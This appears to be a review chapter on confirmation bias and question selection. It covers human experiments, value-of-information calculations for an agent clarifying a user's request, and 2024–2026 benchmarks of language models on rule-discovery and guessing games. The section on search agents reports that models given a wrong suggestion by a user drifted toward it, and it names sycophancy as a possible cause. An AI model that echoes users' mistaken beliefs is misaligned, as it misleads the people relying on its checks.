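These analyses describe what an efficient asker would do under certain assumptions. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, examined whether people choose the most informative test when the task makes that test easy to identify. They showed 105 people pictures of computer chips with three components. Two possible wiring diagrams, one of them correct, stayed on the screen. Participants could switch on a component, see which others came on, and repeat this until they were ready to choose a diagram. Each connection worked 80 per cent of the time. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $1, minus 10 cents for every test.

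Suppose that in the first diagram A switches on B, which switches on C, while in the second A switches on both B and C directly. Switching on A yields only 0.12 bits because it can light up the whole chip under both diagrams, though that possibility makes it an attractive positive test. Switching on B yields 0.61 bits because C can then come on only in the first diagram.

Participants chose the right diagram 87 per cent of the time. A mixture of information gain and positive testing explained their choice of tests better than either alone, and most people used both. Those who relied more on information gain were more accurate. So even with both hypotheses in view and money at stake, people gave some weight to tests that would produce the effects they expected.

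A second experiment showed that experience changed how much people relied on each strategy. The 122 participants first worked on chips with four components. For half of them, a perfect reasoner who used positive testing would have found the right diagram only 62 per cent of the time after one test, compared with 91 per cent using information gain. For the other half, the two strategies were almost equally good. When everyone then did problems from the first experiment, those who had started with problems where positive testing did poorly relied more on information gain.

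The journal version, *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2015), adds an experiment in which time pressure had the opposite effect, pushing people towards positive testing. Checking what one diagram predicts is quicker than comparing two. This suggests that people use positive testing partly to save effort, and can give it up when it starts to hurt their results.

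### When users say "yes" too easily

"Is it A?" and "Is it something other than A?" are equally useful only if users answer reliably. Suppose that A is "delete the drafts", with a probability of 0.8, and that users wrongly say "yes" 30 per cent of the time when the true answer is "no", but never wrongly say "no". The 30 per cent rate is deliberately high, about three times the average effect of acquiescence in surveys.

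With reliable answers, each question would yield 0.72 bits. To allow for errors, the agent subtracts the entropy due to the user's unreliability from the answer's total entropy. The user says "no" to "Is it A?" only when A is wrong and the user answers correctly, which happens 14 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.7), so the total entropy is 0.58 bits. In the 20 per cent of cases where A is wrong, the user's unreliability contributes 0.88 bits, which averages to 0.18 bits over all cases (0.2 × 0.88). The question therefore yields about 0.41 bits.

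The question "Is it something other than A?" gets a "no" 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7), which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits. But the answer is partly random in the 80 per cent of cases where A is right, so 0.71 bits are noise and the question yields only 0.28 bits. The confirming question is more informative because a user who says "yes" to it without thinking will usually be right.

But the two questions lead to different errors. Out of 100 users, 20 mean something other than A. Six of them still answer "yes" to "Is it A?", so the agent misses 30 per cent of the misreadings. All 20 correctly answer "yes" to "Is it something other than A?", but 24 of the 80 users who meant A also say "yes", which produces 24 false alarms. After a "yes" to that question, the probability of A falls from 0.80 to about 0.55, so the agent is less certain than before it asked. After a "yes" to "Is it A?",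 the probability rises to 0.93, but an agent that ignores acquiescence will take it to be 1.

If users wrongly say "yes" only 10 per cent of the time, the confirming question yields 0.59 bits and the disconfirming question 0.48, and the confirming question misses only two misreadings in 100 conversations. These calculations assume that users are equally careless with both wordings, which may not be true of real users. To decide whether six lost folders are worse than 24 false alarms, the agent needs a measure of how much harm each mistake does.

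### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the outcome of the agent's action. To calculate it, the agent finds the action with the lowest expected loss under its current beliefs, then does the same under the beliefs it would hold after each possible answer. The value of the question is the difference between the expected loss without asking and the average expected loss after asking.

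Suppose there are only two readings, delete (probability 0.8) and archive (probability 0.2). Deleting drafts that the user wanted to archive causes a loss of 10 units, because the files are gone. Archiving drafts that the user wanted to delete causes a loss of 1, because the user has to delete them later. If the agent doesn't ask, its expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for deleting and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for archiving. The best action without asking is to archive, even though the user probably wants deletion.

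A reliable answer would reduce the loss to zero, so a question is worth up to 0.8 units. The agent should ask if the loss from interrupting the user is less than 0.8 units, and otherwise archive the drafts without asking. The table shows how the question's value changes with the probability of deletion.

| Probability that the user wants deletion | Information from a reliable answer | Best action without asking | Value of the answer |
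|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 bit | Archive | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 bits | Archive | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 bits | Archive | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | Delete | 0.10 |

As the agent's confidence that it should delete rises from 0.50 to 0.90, the question yields fewer bits but becomes more valuable. Without asking, the agent would still archive because deleting is too risky, and archiving is increasingly likely to be the wrong choice. Deleting without asking makes sense only once the probability passes 10/11, or about 0.91, and the question's value then falls quickly. An agent that asked only when it was most uncertain would not ask when the answer is most valuable.

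When users wrongly say "yes" 30 per cent of the time, the disconfirming question yields fewer bits than the confirming one but, with the same losses for each mistake, is worth nearly three times as much. If the agent asks the confirming question, "Should I delete the drafts?", and deletes them when the user says "yes", it will wrongly delete them in 6 per cent of all conversations. The expected loss falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the question is worth 0.2. If the agent asks the disconfirming question, "Do you want to archive them instead?", and archives them when the user says "yes", it will wrongly archive them in 24 per cent of conversations, but each mistake carries a loss of only 1. The expected loss falls to 0.24, so the question is worth 0.56.

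If both mistakes have a loss of 1, the result is reversed, and the confirming question is worth 0.14 while the disconfirming one is worth nothing. Even after a "yes" to the disconfirming question, the user is slightly more likely to want deletion than archiving, so the agent would delete whatever the user said. A question can provide information and still be useless if no answer would change what the asker does.

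In this two-reading example, the better wording makes "yes" approve what the agent would have done without asking, which is archiving with the unequal costs and deletion with equal costs. To choose this wording, the agent doesn't need to know how often its users say "yes" by mistake, because that rate multiplies the expected harm from both kinds of mistake equally. It still needs a rough idea of the probabilities and costs.

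Jones and Sugden tested whether people buy information according to its value. They turned the selection task into a game in which players started with points, spent them to turn over cards, and won more for correctly judging whether a statement of the form "every A is a B" was true of a sample of four cards. Points increased a player's chance of winning a cash prize. Players inspected the whole pack before the four cards were dealt, and Jones and Sugden had arranged the probabilities so that the two logically relevant cards were equally informative. Players therefore had no reason based on rarity to prefer the card that could confirm the statement.

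Participants still showed a strong confirmation bias. They bought cards that could fit the statement but could not disprove it, then treated what they found as support when judging it. Experience with the task did not remove the bias. Jones and Sugden suggest that the reasoning is internally consistent and self-reinforcing, since a person who counts such a card as evidence will also think it was worth buying. The bias is harder to explain as a sensible response to a world of rare properties, unless people were applying a habit from that world to a task it didn't suit.

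### What the calculations take for granted

Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis raise nine open questions about treating people as efficient experimenters, and group their objections under two broader problems. One is that the models depend on many assumptions about what people know, believe, want and can calculate. Researchers often choose assumptions that make the observed behaviour look reasonable. Assuming rarity, sparsity or single predictions makes positive testing look good, and a researcher who starts from the behaviour can usually find an assumption like these. Defences of positive testing are more convincing when someone checks the assumption separately, as Perfors and Navarro did by asking people to list rules.

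A model of this kind also need not describe how people think. Oaksford and Chater allow that people may fit their analysis because of innate constraints or learning, without calculating any probabilities. A person or an AI model could therefore ask efficient questions in familiar situations and poor ones elsewhere.

The other problem is that some questions don't fit the mathematics. To calculate a question's worth, the asker needs a list of hypotheses, a list of possible questions, the probability of each answer and a way to value the answers. People often start without a list of hypotheses, and they can't always do the calculation. In the folder example, no question can yield more than 1.74 bits, because the example allows only four readings. "What should happen to the old drafts?" can't score higher than "Which of the four do you want?", because the calculation leaves out any answer the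 agent hasn't thought of.

An agent that chooses questions by expected information gain or value of information needs possible readings of the request and a probability for each. These often come from the same language model that might have misunderstood the request, and errors in the probabilities can stop the agent from asking. Suppose that asking has a loss of 0.6 units, a mistaken deletion has a loss of 10, and the agent puts the probability that the user wants deletion at 0.95 when it should be 0.80. The agent calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for deleting without asking, so it deletes, but the actual expected loss is 2.

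## 2024 to 2026: language models take the rule-discovery test

Wason's number task suits language models because it uses only text, and its experimenter can be replaced by a short program. Researchers began giving models versions of it in 2024. At first they mainly counted how many rules the models found. In later studies, they recorded which tests the models chose and tried to change those choices with methods that had worked on people.

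### Fifty hidden rules and a machine that lights up

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 50 hidden rules about three numbers. For each rule, a model could test up to 30 triples before making a single guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 14 rules right (28 per cent), and came close on another ten. One kind of near miss was answering x < y < z when the rule also allowed equal numbers. Weaker models often repeated tests, and DeepSeek-v2.5 used almost ten tests per rule on triples it had already tried.

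Banatt and colleagues describe confirmation bias as a common failure. For example, a model that has heard "yes" to three equal numbers may keep testing equal numbers instead of trying a rising triple, which would show whether the rule is x ≤ y ≤ z. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Banatt's study reported how often models guessed correctly and did not focus on the bias. It also mentions a small 2025 study by Daniel O'Leary, which looked for the bias in how similar a model's successive guesses were, not in which triples it chose.

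Another task came from child psychology. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) told models about a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Depending on the rule, the machine needs either any one blicket (the "or" rule) or all of them together (the "and" rule). The model could move objects on or off the machine for up to 32 steps and was then asked which ones were blickets.

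Models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with "and" than with "or". The "and" rule is no harder in itself, since a program that always chose the most informative action solved every game, but it is harder for anyone who expects "or". If a model tries eight objects one at a time and the rule is "and" with two blickets, the light stays off every time. This rules out "or" but leaves 247 possible sets of blickets. The model would learn much more by putting all eight on the machine and taking each one off in turn, because the light goes out whenever a blicket is missing.

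Besides choosing poor tests, most models misread good evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues showed models the complete record of the perfect program's tests, which left only one possible answer. In the "and" games, every model did better with this record than with one from GPT-4o's own exploration, but all except DeepSeek's reasoning model still fell well short of a perfect score. Human adults also lean towards "or", while four-year-olds accept "and" when the evidence supports it, so GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models learned this tendency from text written by adults.

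They reduced the bias by having a model list many hypotheses, weight them equally, and choose actions that would rule out as many as possible. Without such help, models seem to struggle to think of new kinds of rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews this and other blicket studies and concludes that none of the systems in them could revise its set of hypotheses once that set proved inadequate.

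### Eighty games of 45 rounds

Jhaveri and colleagues built a version of Wason's task that records in each round whether the triple a model tests fits its current guess. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, including the hidden one. For the triple (−9, 55, −71), the four are "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". The model guesses the rule, tests a triple, receives a "yes" or "no" on whether it fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It gets no feedback on its guesses. Each model played 80 games.

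To score a test, a second model translates the guess into a short computer program, which checks the triple. If the guess is "the numbers are decreasing", the program returns "true" for 9-6-3, so that test counts as compatible, or positive. It returns "false" for 1-2-3, which counts as incompatible, or negative. The I:C ratio is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones, up to the first correct guess. A separate model judges whether a guess matches the hidden rule. One researcher checked 200 decisions of each kind and agreed with at least 98.5 per cent of them.

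A model's stated guess is a fair but imperfect record of what it currently thinks. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess again from the same point in a game, it gave an equivalent rule 82 per cent of the time. The measure of success is generous, because a game counts as solved if any of the 45 guesses is right, even if the model abandons that guess in the next round.

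The study tested eight models, three of them both with and without "thinking" (writing out their reasoning before answering), for a total of 11 configurations. With the ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The I:C ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, which means that between 58 and 88 per cent of each configuration's tests were positive. Across models and prompts, higher ratios went with more success.

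Jhaveri and colleagues call this preference "confirmation bias". They acknowledge that a positive test can falsify a guess that is too broad, but say that their hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was. But the 16 rules in the test games vary widely in breadth. Of all triples of whole numbers from −99 to 100, three of the rules cover at least 70 per cent, while "all cubes", "all primes" and "all end in 1" each cover less than 1 per cent. A model that guesses "decreasing" when the rule is "all end in 1" can discover its mistake with a positive test such as 9-6-3.

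QwQ-32B found the hidden rule in 76 per cent of the games about number properties, the group that includes those three narrow rules, but in only 7 per cent of the games about positive and negative signs. This difference is consistent with positive tests working better when the rule is narrow, though "all primes" may also be easier to think of than "mixed signs".

### More thinking, fewer negative tests

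The three models that played both with and without thinking ran fewer negative tests with thinking. If positive testing were the main obstacle, we would expect thinking to help by producing more negative tests.

| Model | Thinking | Games solved (of 80) | Solved only after testing | I:C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 5 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 17 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 18 | 4 | 0.72 |
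| Qwen3-14B | On | 27 | 17 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 26 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 33 | 21 | 0.14 |

The fourth column leaves out games in which the model's opening guess was right. Qwen3-32B solved 21 games through testing with thinking on and eight with it off, although its share of negative tests fell from a third to about an eighth with thinking on. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that a drop in confirmation bias does not explain the gains from thinking. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its opening guess, and found no other rules in 45 rounds of testing.

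One explanation is that some positive tests are more informative than others. Suppose a model that has seen (−9, 55, −71) guesses "all odd". Both (1, 3, 5) and (−3, 51, −77) are positive tests of that guess. A "yes" to the first would rule out "mixed signs" and "the middle number is the largest", but a "yes" to the second would rule out neither. A model that reasons before it answers can pick the more informative triple, but the ratio counts both the same way.

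Some of the negative tests may also be mistakes. In one game, a model's stated rule was that all the numbers were prime, but it then tested 2-4-35. The test may have been an attempt to falsify the rule or an error in applying it. Such errors seem more likely in a model that answers immediately, and they would raise the I:C ratio of weak models without helping them much to find the rule.

### Two prompts from psychology

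Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two aids that had helped people with Wason's task. With the dual-goal prompt, the model has to find a DAX rule and a MED rule, as in the 1980 experiment, and state both in every round. With the think-in-opposites prompt, the model has to reverse one feature of the example at a time and check whether the triple still fits the rule.

The table gives simple averages over the configurations in each group.

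| | Thinking: success | Thinking: I:C | No thinking: success | No thinking: I:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Dual-goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |

According to the paper's summary, such prompts raised success from 42 to 56 per cent on average. Those figures match the averages for the six thinking configurations alone. Across all 11 configurations, success rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Without thinking, the opposites prompt helped a little and the dual-goal prompt did harm. With the dual-goal prompt, neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3-32B solved any game after its opening guess. Stating two rules may help a model only if it can work out what they imply before it answers.

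For thinking models, the benefit is large and statistically clear, but the study does not isolate its cause. The opposites prompt ends with a direct instruction to run negative tests as well as positive ones ("test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea"), and that instruction might have worked without any mention of opposites. A similar doubt applies to the lesson that Branchini and colleagues gave to people.

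A smaller experiment gives a reason to doubt that negative tests are valuable in themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with thinking on, a list of 12 possible rules and told them all were equally likely. Each game allowed five guesses and four tests. With the ordinary prompt, the I:C ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.19 or less in the main games. These games were much shorter, so the comparison is rough, but the list of alternatives seems to have increased negative testing without any advice about bias.

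Adding the opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, to 1.91 and 2.05. Their success rates hardly changed, with Qwen3-14B staying at 79 per cent and Qwen3-32B going from 77 to 79. Jhaveri and colleagues think these games were too simple to reveal a benefit. But when all the candidate rules are known, a test's value depends on how well it separates them. Negative tests may help most when a model has not thought of the right rule, because they can get a "yes" that none of its ideas predicted.

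### Training a model to test differently

A prompt has to be included every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the models to have the habit without it. They recorded a "teacher" model playing 1,600 games, which produced 72,000 tests and the reasoning behind each. They then trained a "student" model to reproduce those tests from only the ordinary prompt.

| Student | Teacher | Success | I:C |
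|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with the opposites prompt | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the opposites prompt | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with the opposites prompt | 64% | 0.33 |

The small model doubled its success rate, to 44 per cent, by copying the larger model's ordinary play, in which nearly 90 per cent of tests were positive. Its own I:C ratio did not clearly change. It reached 59 per cent when the play it copied came from the larger model using the opposites prompt. This difference is the best evidence in the study that the opposites strategy helps, because only the larger model's prompt differed between the two cases.

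The training partly carried over to the blicket task. In a version with a third possible rule, that exactly one blicket must be on the machine, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57 to 77 per cent after training on number games alone. Telling the untrained model to think in opposites raised it to 86 per cent. None of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B clearly improved.

Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the models competition mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and allowed up to five more attempts. Training raised the share of problems Qwen3-8B solved from 33 to 60 per cent on one set and from 30 to 40 per cent on a harder set. The larger model's gains were too small to be statistically clear. Trying a new approach after hearing that an answer is wrong resembles giving up a falsified hypothesis, but it does not involve choosing a test. The mathematics experiment also had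 no comparison student trained to copy ordinary play, so the improvement could have come from practice at long sequences of attempts rather than from thinking in opposites.

### Categories instead of numbers

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers because models have very probably read about 2-4-6 and its solution. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and has to work out what they have in common. The answer is "animals", but all three are vertebrates, so a player will probably start with a narrower guess. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories.

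On each turn, the player either guesses the category or tests three new items and states its current hypothesis. It is then told whether the guess is right or whether all three items fit. Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns. Each model also judged the answers in its own games, in separate conversations without the game history. A person checked a sample of these judgements, and wrong ones made little difference to success.

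The judging model also labelled each test as positive or negative, using the player's hypothesis and stated reason for choosing the items. This has an advantage over the I:C ratio, because an accidental negative test should not count as an attempt to falsify the hypothesis. But each model's score then depends on its own interpretation of those reasons.

GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75 per cent of games, the most of any model, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Among the instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with 41 per cent. Small reasoning models did badly, and GPT-5-Nano solved only 12 per cent.

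Positive tests made up 66 to 82 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' tests. They were a minority in several of the stronger reasoning models, at 39 per cent for GPT-5-Mini, 27 for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24 for GPT-OSS-20B. In the number games, by contrast, even Gemini 2.5 Pro ran mostly positive tests. Across the 12 models, those that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.78).

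Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games. For a typical player, it implies a success rate of about 75 per cent when a fifth of the tests are positive and about 20 per cent when four-fifths are. But it doesn't account for the category the player had to find. "Artifact" was by far the hardest category, and it also had the highest share of positive tests. Most language models solved 0 to 30 per cent of those games. A player that can't think of anything else the items might have in common will probably keep testing its current idea, so a category's difficulty could cause both the positive tests and the failure.

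### What happens turn by turn

Bertolazzi and colleagues also checked what each test could have revealed. They used GPT-5-Mini to classify the relation between each hypothesis and the correct category as one of Klayman and Ha's five types. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns. A negative test can falsify such a hypothesis only if the items belong to the correct category. For example, a player who believes the answer is "vertebrate" will learn that it is too narrow by testing an ant, a crab and a worm, but not by testing a chair, a spoon and a brick.

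GPT-OSS-20B's tests falsified its hypothesis on 59 per cent of turns, compared with 18 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick. Models that ran more positive tests had fewer falsifications, with a correlation of −0.94. The correlation is this strong partly because the two measures overlap. When most hypotheses are too narrow, the number of negative tests is close to the number of chances to falsify a hypothesis.

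A player who finds out that a hypothesis is wrong still needs a better one. GPT-5.2-Chat falsified its hypotheses less often than GPT-OSS-20B but solved more games. When the strongest models failed, they had often moved to hypotheses that only overlapped with the answer, or to hypotheses about spelling, such as that all the items begin with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat tried at least one hypothesis about the form of the words in 92 per cent of its failed games. Some strong models also reached the right category but never guessed it.

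Llama-4-Maverick relied on guessing, making almost seven guesses per game. Bertolazzi and colleagues regard this as a passive strategy, but it has some merit, because the answer "incorrect" to a guess of "vertebrate" reveals an error that no positive test could. Such a guess resembles asking a user "Do you mean only the drafts?", although a user would probably say what was missing, and the judge in this game does not.

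### Whether positive testing is a general fault

Bertolazzi and colleagues drew the examples in their games from a subcategory of the answer, so a player who ran only positive tests was certain to do badly. They did this to reproduce the situation in Wason's task, and they do not argue that negative tests are always better. Their results show that some models do much better than others when their first idea is too narrow.

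Showing a general fault would also require games in which the first idea is usually too broad, such as "animal" when the answer is "vertebrate". In those games, a model that ran three negative tests for every positive one, as GPT-OSS-20B did, would waste most of its turns unless it changed its approach. A benchmark that mixed both kinds of game would show whether models adapt or have a fixed habit.

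There is some reason to suspect that a learned habit helps models in these games. Replacing numbers with words stops a model from recalling the answer to Wason's task, but the model could still recall the task's lesson, which is that the rule is broader than it looks and that one should try to prove oneself wrong. A model that had learned this lesson from textbooks would do well in the games, but the habit might not help it with a user's request.

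Together, the two studies provide strong evidence that many models from 2025 and early 2026 ran mostly positive tests in games like Wason's, and that this hurt them when their guesses were too narrow. The evidence that positive testing causes failure elsewhere is much weaker, since Qwen3 solved more games with thinking on even though it ran fewer negative tests.

### Newer models

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) let newer, stronger models experiment in simulated worlds with altered physics. In one world, a force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly switched the force off. While holding a blue ball, GPT-6 Astra noticed the red ball start to move. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would cause the delay again. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued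 with its plan.

This is a single example and not a count of positive tests, but many of Wason's students failed to follow up surprises in this way. GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate was still only 17 per cent when it explored freely and 29 per cent when the instructions gave it guidance about the task. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly reports that agents often failed to investigate systematically until they had structured guidance, and suggests that some of their behaviour may be a form of confirmation bias.

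### When the user supplies the wrong hypothesis

In all of these games, the model came up with its own hypotheses, but real users often include one in their request. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) tested ten models as search agents, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each agent had to answer questions about invented people and events, such as who wrote a certain set of tables. Three documents supported the right person and three supported the wrong one, but those supporting the right person were first-hand records from the time. The agent could search and open documents up to eight times in total.

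In some trials, the user also named an incorrect person as the answer they believed was right, said they were not sure, and asked the agent to check. The table shows how much this reduced accuracy, in percentage points, and where the agent mainly went wrong. Xiao and Yu left out Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
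| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Its searches missed the evidence for the right answer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Its searches missed the evidence for the right answer |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | It found the evidence but did not open it |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | It opened the evidence and still answered wrongly |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | It opened the evidence and still answered wrongly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | It opened the evidence and still answered wrongly |
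| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | – |

GPT-5.6 Luna included the wrong person's name in 14 per cent of its searches when the user named nobody, and in 79 per cent when the user suggested that person. The search tool matched keywords, so searches for that name mostly brought up documents that supported the suggestion. The share of trials in which Luna found any evidence for the right person fell from 76 to about 20 per cent. Searching for the suspected name is a natural way to check a claim, but it is much like a positive test, and it will nearly always find support if a document makes the same mistake as the user.

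Xiao and Yu warn that the loss of accuracy could come from confirmation bias, from trust in the user, or from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. One comparison suggests that the agents don't generally become attached to any hypothesis they start with. When they had to state their own hypothesis before searching, none became clearly less accurate, and GLM-5 improved. But their hypotheses differed from the user's in content as well as origin, so this evidence is not conclusive. Trusting the user is also often reasonable. When the user suggested the right person, most models became more accurate, and Luna gained 30.5 points.

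Xiao and Yu then told six of the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. When the user had made a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised accuracy by 40 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 for Luna, 30 for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next. It made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the suggestion had not misled. MiniMax M2.5 opened the opposing evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. GLM-5 was already opening that evidence before the instruction and did so hardly any more often afterward, so its improvement must have come mainly from how it used the documents.

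## 2025 and 2026: do models' questions separate the remaining possibilities?

How informative a test is in Wason's number task is hard to calculate without a complete list of the possible rules. Guessing games avoid this problem. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If researchers know all the candidates, they can work out which ones each answer would eliminate and score each question by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty from its answer.

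Since 2025 several groups have used such games to study how well language models ask questions. The games resemble clarifying a request more than Wason's task does, because the model has to put a question into words.

### Naming a candidate or dividing the list

A player can name one candidate ("Is it a penguin?") or ask about a property that only some candidates have ("Can it fly?"). When many candidates are equally likely, the property question usually yields more information.

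Mosher and Hornsby found in 1966 that children move from naming candidates to dividing the list as they get older. Bartley's *Experimental Studies of 9-15 Year Old Children's Use of Categorisation* (1982) describes their experiment. Ninety boys looked at 42 pictures of familiar things and played two games in which they had to find the picture the experimenter had in mind, which was the saw in the first game and the doll in the second. The average numbers of questions in the table come from the first game.

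| Average age | Boys who asked any property questions | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 of 30 | 26 |
| 8 | 26 of 30 | 15 |
| 11 | 30 of 30 | 11 |

Someone who halved the pictures each time would need at most six questions, and someone who named them in random order would need 21 or 22 on average. Even the eleven-year-olds were therefore far from the best possible strategy.

Some of their property questions tested only one candidate. For example, only one of the pictures showed a sailing boat, so "Does it have a sail?" amounted to guessing that picture. Mosher and Hornsby called such questions pseudoconstraints. Bartley then ran similar games with 108 children aged 9 to 15. The older children asked more questions about categories, but they didn't solve the games in significantly fewer questions. Counting property questions is therefore not enough, because a question's usefulness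 depends on how evenly it divides the remaining candidates.

Naming a candidate is sometimes the best choice. In *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search*, Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015) gave children and young adults ten possible reasons why a man was late for work. If all ten are equally likely, naming one yields 0.47 bits. If one reason explains a quarter of late arrivals, naming it yields 0.81 bits. Even the seven- and eight-year-olds asked more property questions when the reasons were equally likely. The question-asking system in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) switches to "Is it X?" when only two candidates are left, because naming either one then identifies the answer.

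### Questions that could teach nothing

A question rules nothing out if its answer would be the same for every remaining possibility. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, October 2025) measured how often people and models ask such questions in a version of the board game Battleship. A "Captain" tries to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. A "Spotter", who can see the whole grid, answers the questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Three models played 54 games each as Captain, with GPT-5 as their Spotter.

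To score a question, a program generates many arrangements of ships that fit what the Captain has learned so far. A model translates the question into code, which the program runs on each arrangement. The more evenly the answers split, the higher the question scores. The calculation assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, so the highest possible score is 0.53 bits.

To improve the questions, Grand and colleagues then had the model suggest up to ten, and the program asked the one with the highest expected information gain. The playing score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares hit.

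| Captain | Questions that could teach nothing | Average information | Playing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8% | 0.35 bits | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.5% | 0.24 bits | 0.37 |
| Llama-4-Scout, best of several | 0.2% | 0.47 bits | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.30 bits | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, best of several | 1.2% | 0.48 bits | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 0.47 bits | 0.72 |
| GPT-5, best of several | 0.0% | 0.50 bits | 0.70 |

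Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o were weak models even in 2025. GPT-5 already asked more informative questions than people did and had little room to improve.

Choosing among several questions nearly eliminated the worthless ones and raised the two weaker models to GPT-5's level of information per question. The weaker models could evidently produce good questions but did not reliably pick them. Their play hardly improved, though, because they still chose their own shots and made poor use of the answers.

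Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.69 when the model still asked its own questions but a program chose the shots, using all the answers so far. Better questions raised the score to 0.74. The same program scored 0.61 without any questions, so the answers to Llama's own questions were useful, but the model had used them poorly when choosing shots itself.

The methods also worked in the game Guess Who?, where the player had eight questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. When a program chose among the model's questions and made the final guess, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62 to 90 per cent, and Llama-4-Scout's from 30 to 72.

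An agent clarifying a request can fail in the same way. It might ask a good question about the old drafts, learn that the user is still working on the costs, and delete `costs_draft` anyway.

### What models ask when they can ask anything

In Battleship, the Captain knows the possibilities and can ask only yes-or-no questions. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) instead gave a model 50 turns to identify one of 858 everyday objects without seeing a list of them. The model could ask almost any question except "What is the object?", and a second copy of the model answered.

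Llama-3.3 70B identified 39 per cent of the objects. Roughly 38 per cent of its questions were about physical attributes such as size or material, 24 per cent about what the object is for, 14 per cent about a category, and 3 per cent about where people find it. Another 22 per cent named an object, mostly in the later turns.

Hutson and colleagues used two measures of how much information a question gained. The first was how far the answer shifted an estimate of the object's properties, and the second was how many objects in a database of everyday facts the answer ruled out. Questions about attributes scored highest on both. Guesses that named an object scored slightly above average on the first and slightly below average on the second, so the study doesn't establish how wasteful those guesses were.

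The model also tended to ask nearly identical questions in a row, such as whether the object came from Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Hutson and colleagues introduced a rule against asking the same type of question twice in a row and used another copy of the model to enforce it. This raised the success rate from 39 to 80 per cent and cut the average length of a successful game from 23 questions to 13. The rule stops a model from naming one object after another, but also from asking about size and then material, which can be a sensible sequence. The gain therefore shows that variety helped, but not that any one type of question was at fault.

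Only 6 per cent of Llama's questions were open, although the rules allowed them. When Hutson and colleagues required open questions for everything except final guesses, Llama's success rate rose to 97 per cent and GPT-4o's rose from 64 to 99. This is partly because the answer to an open question can contain much more than one bit of information. "What is it made of?" gets a useful reply whatever the object is, while "Is it metal?" may only rule out metal. Two volunteers who were new to the game identified 89 per cent of their objects.

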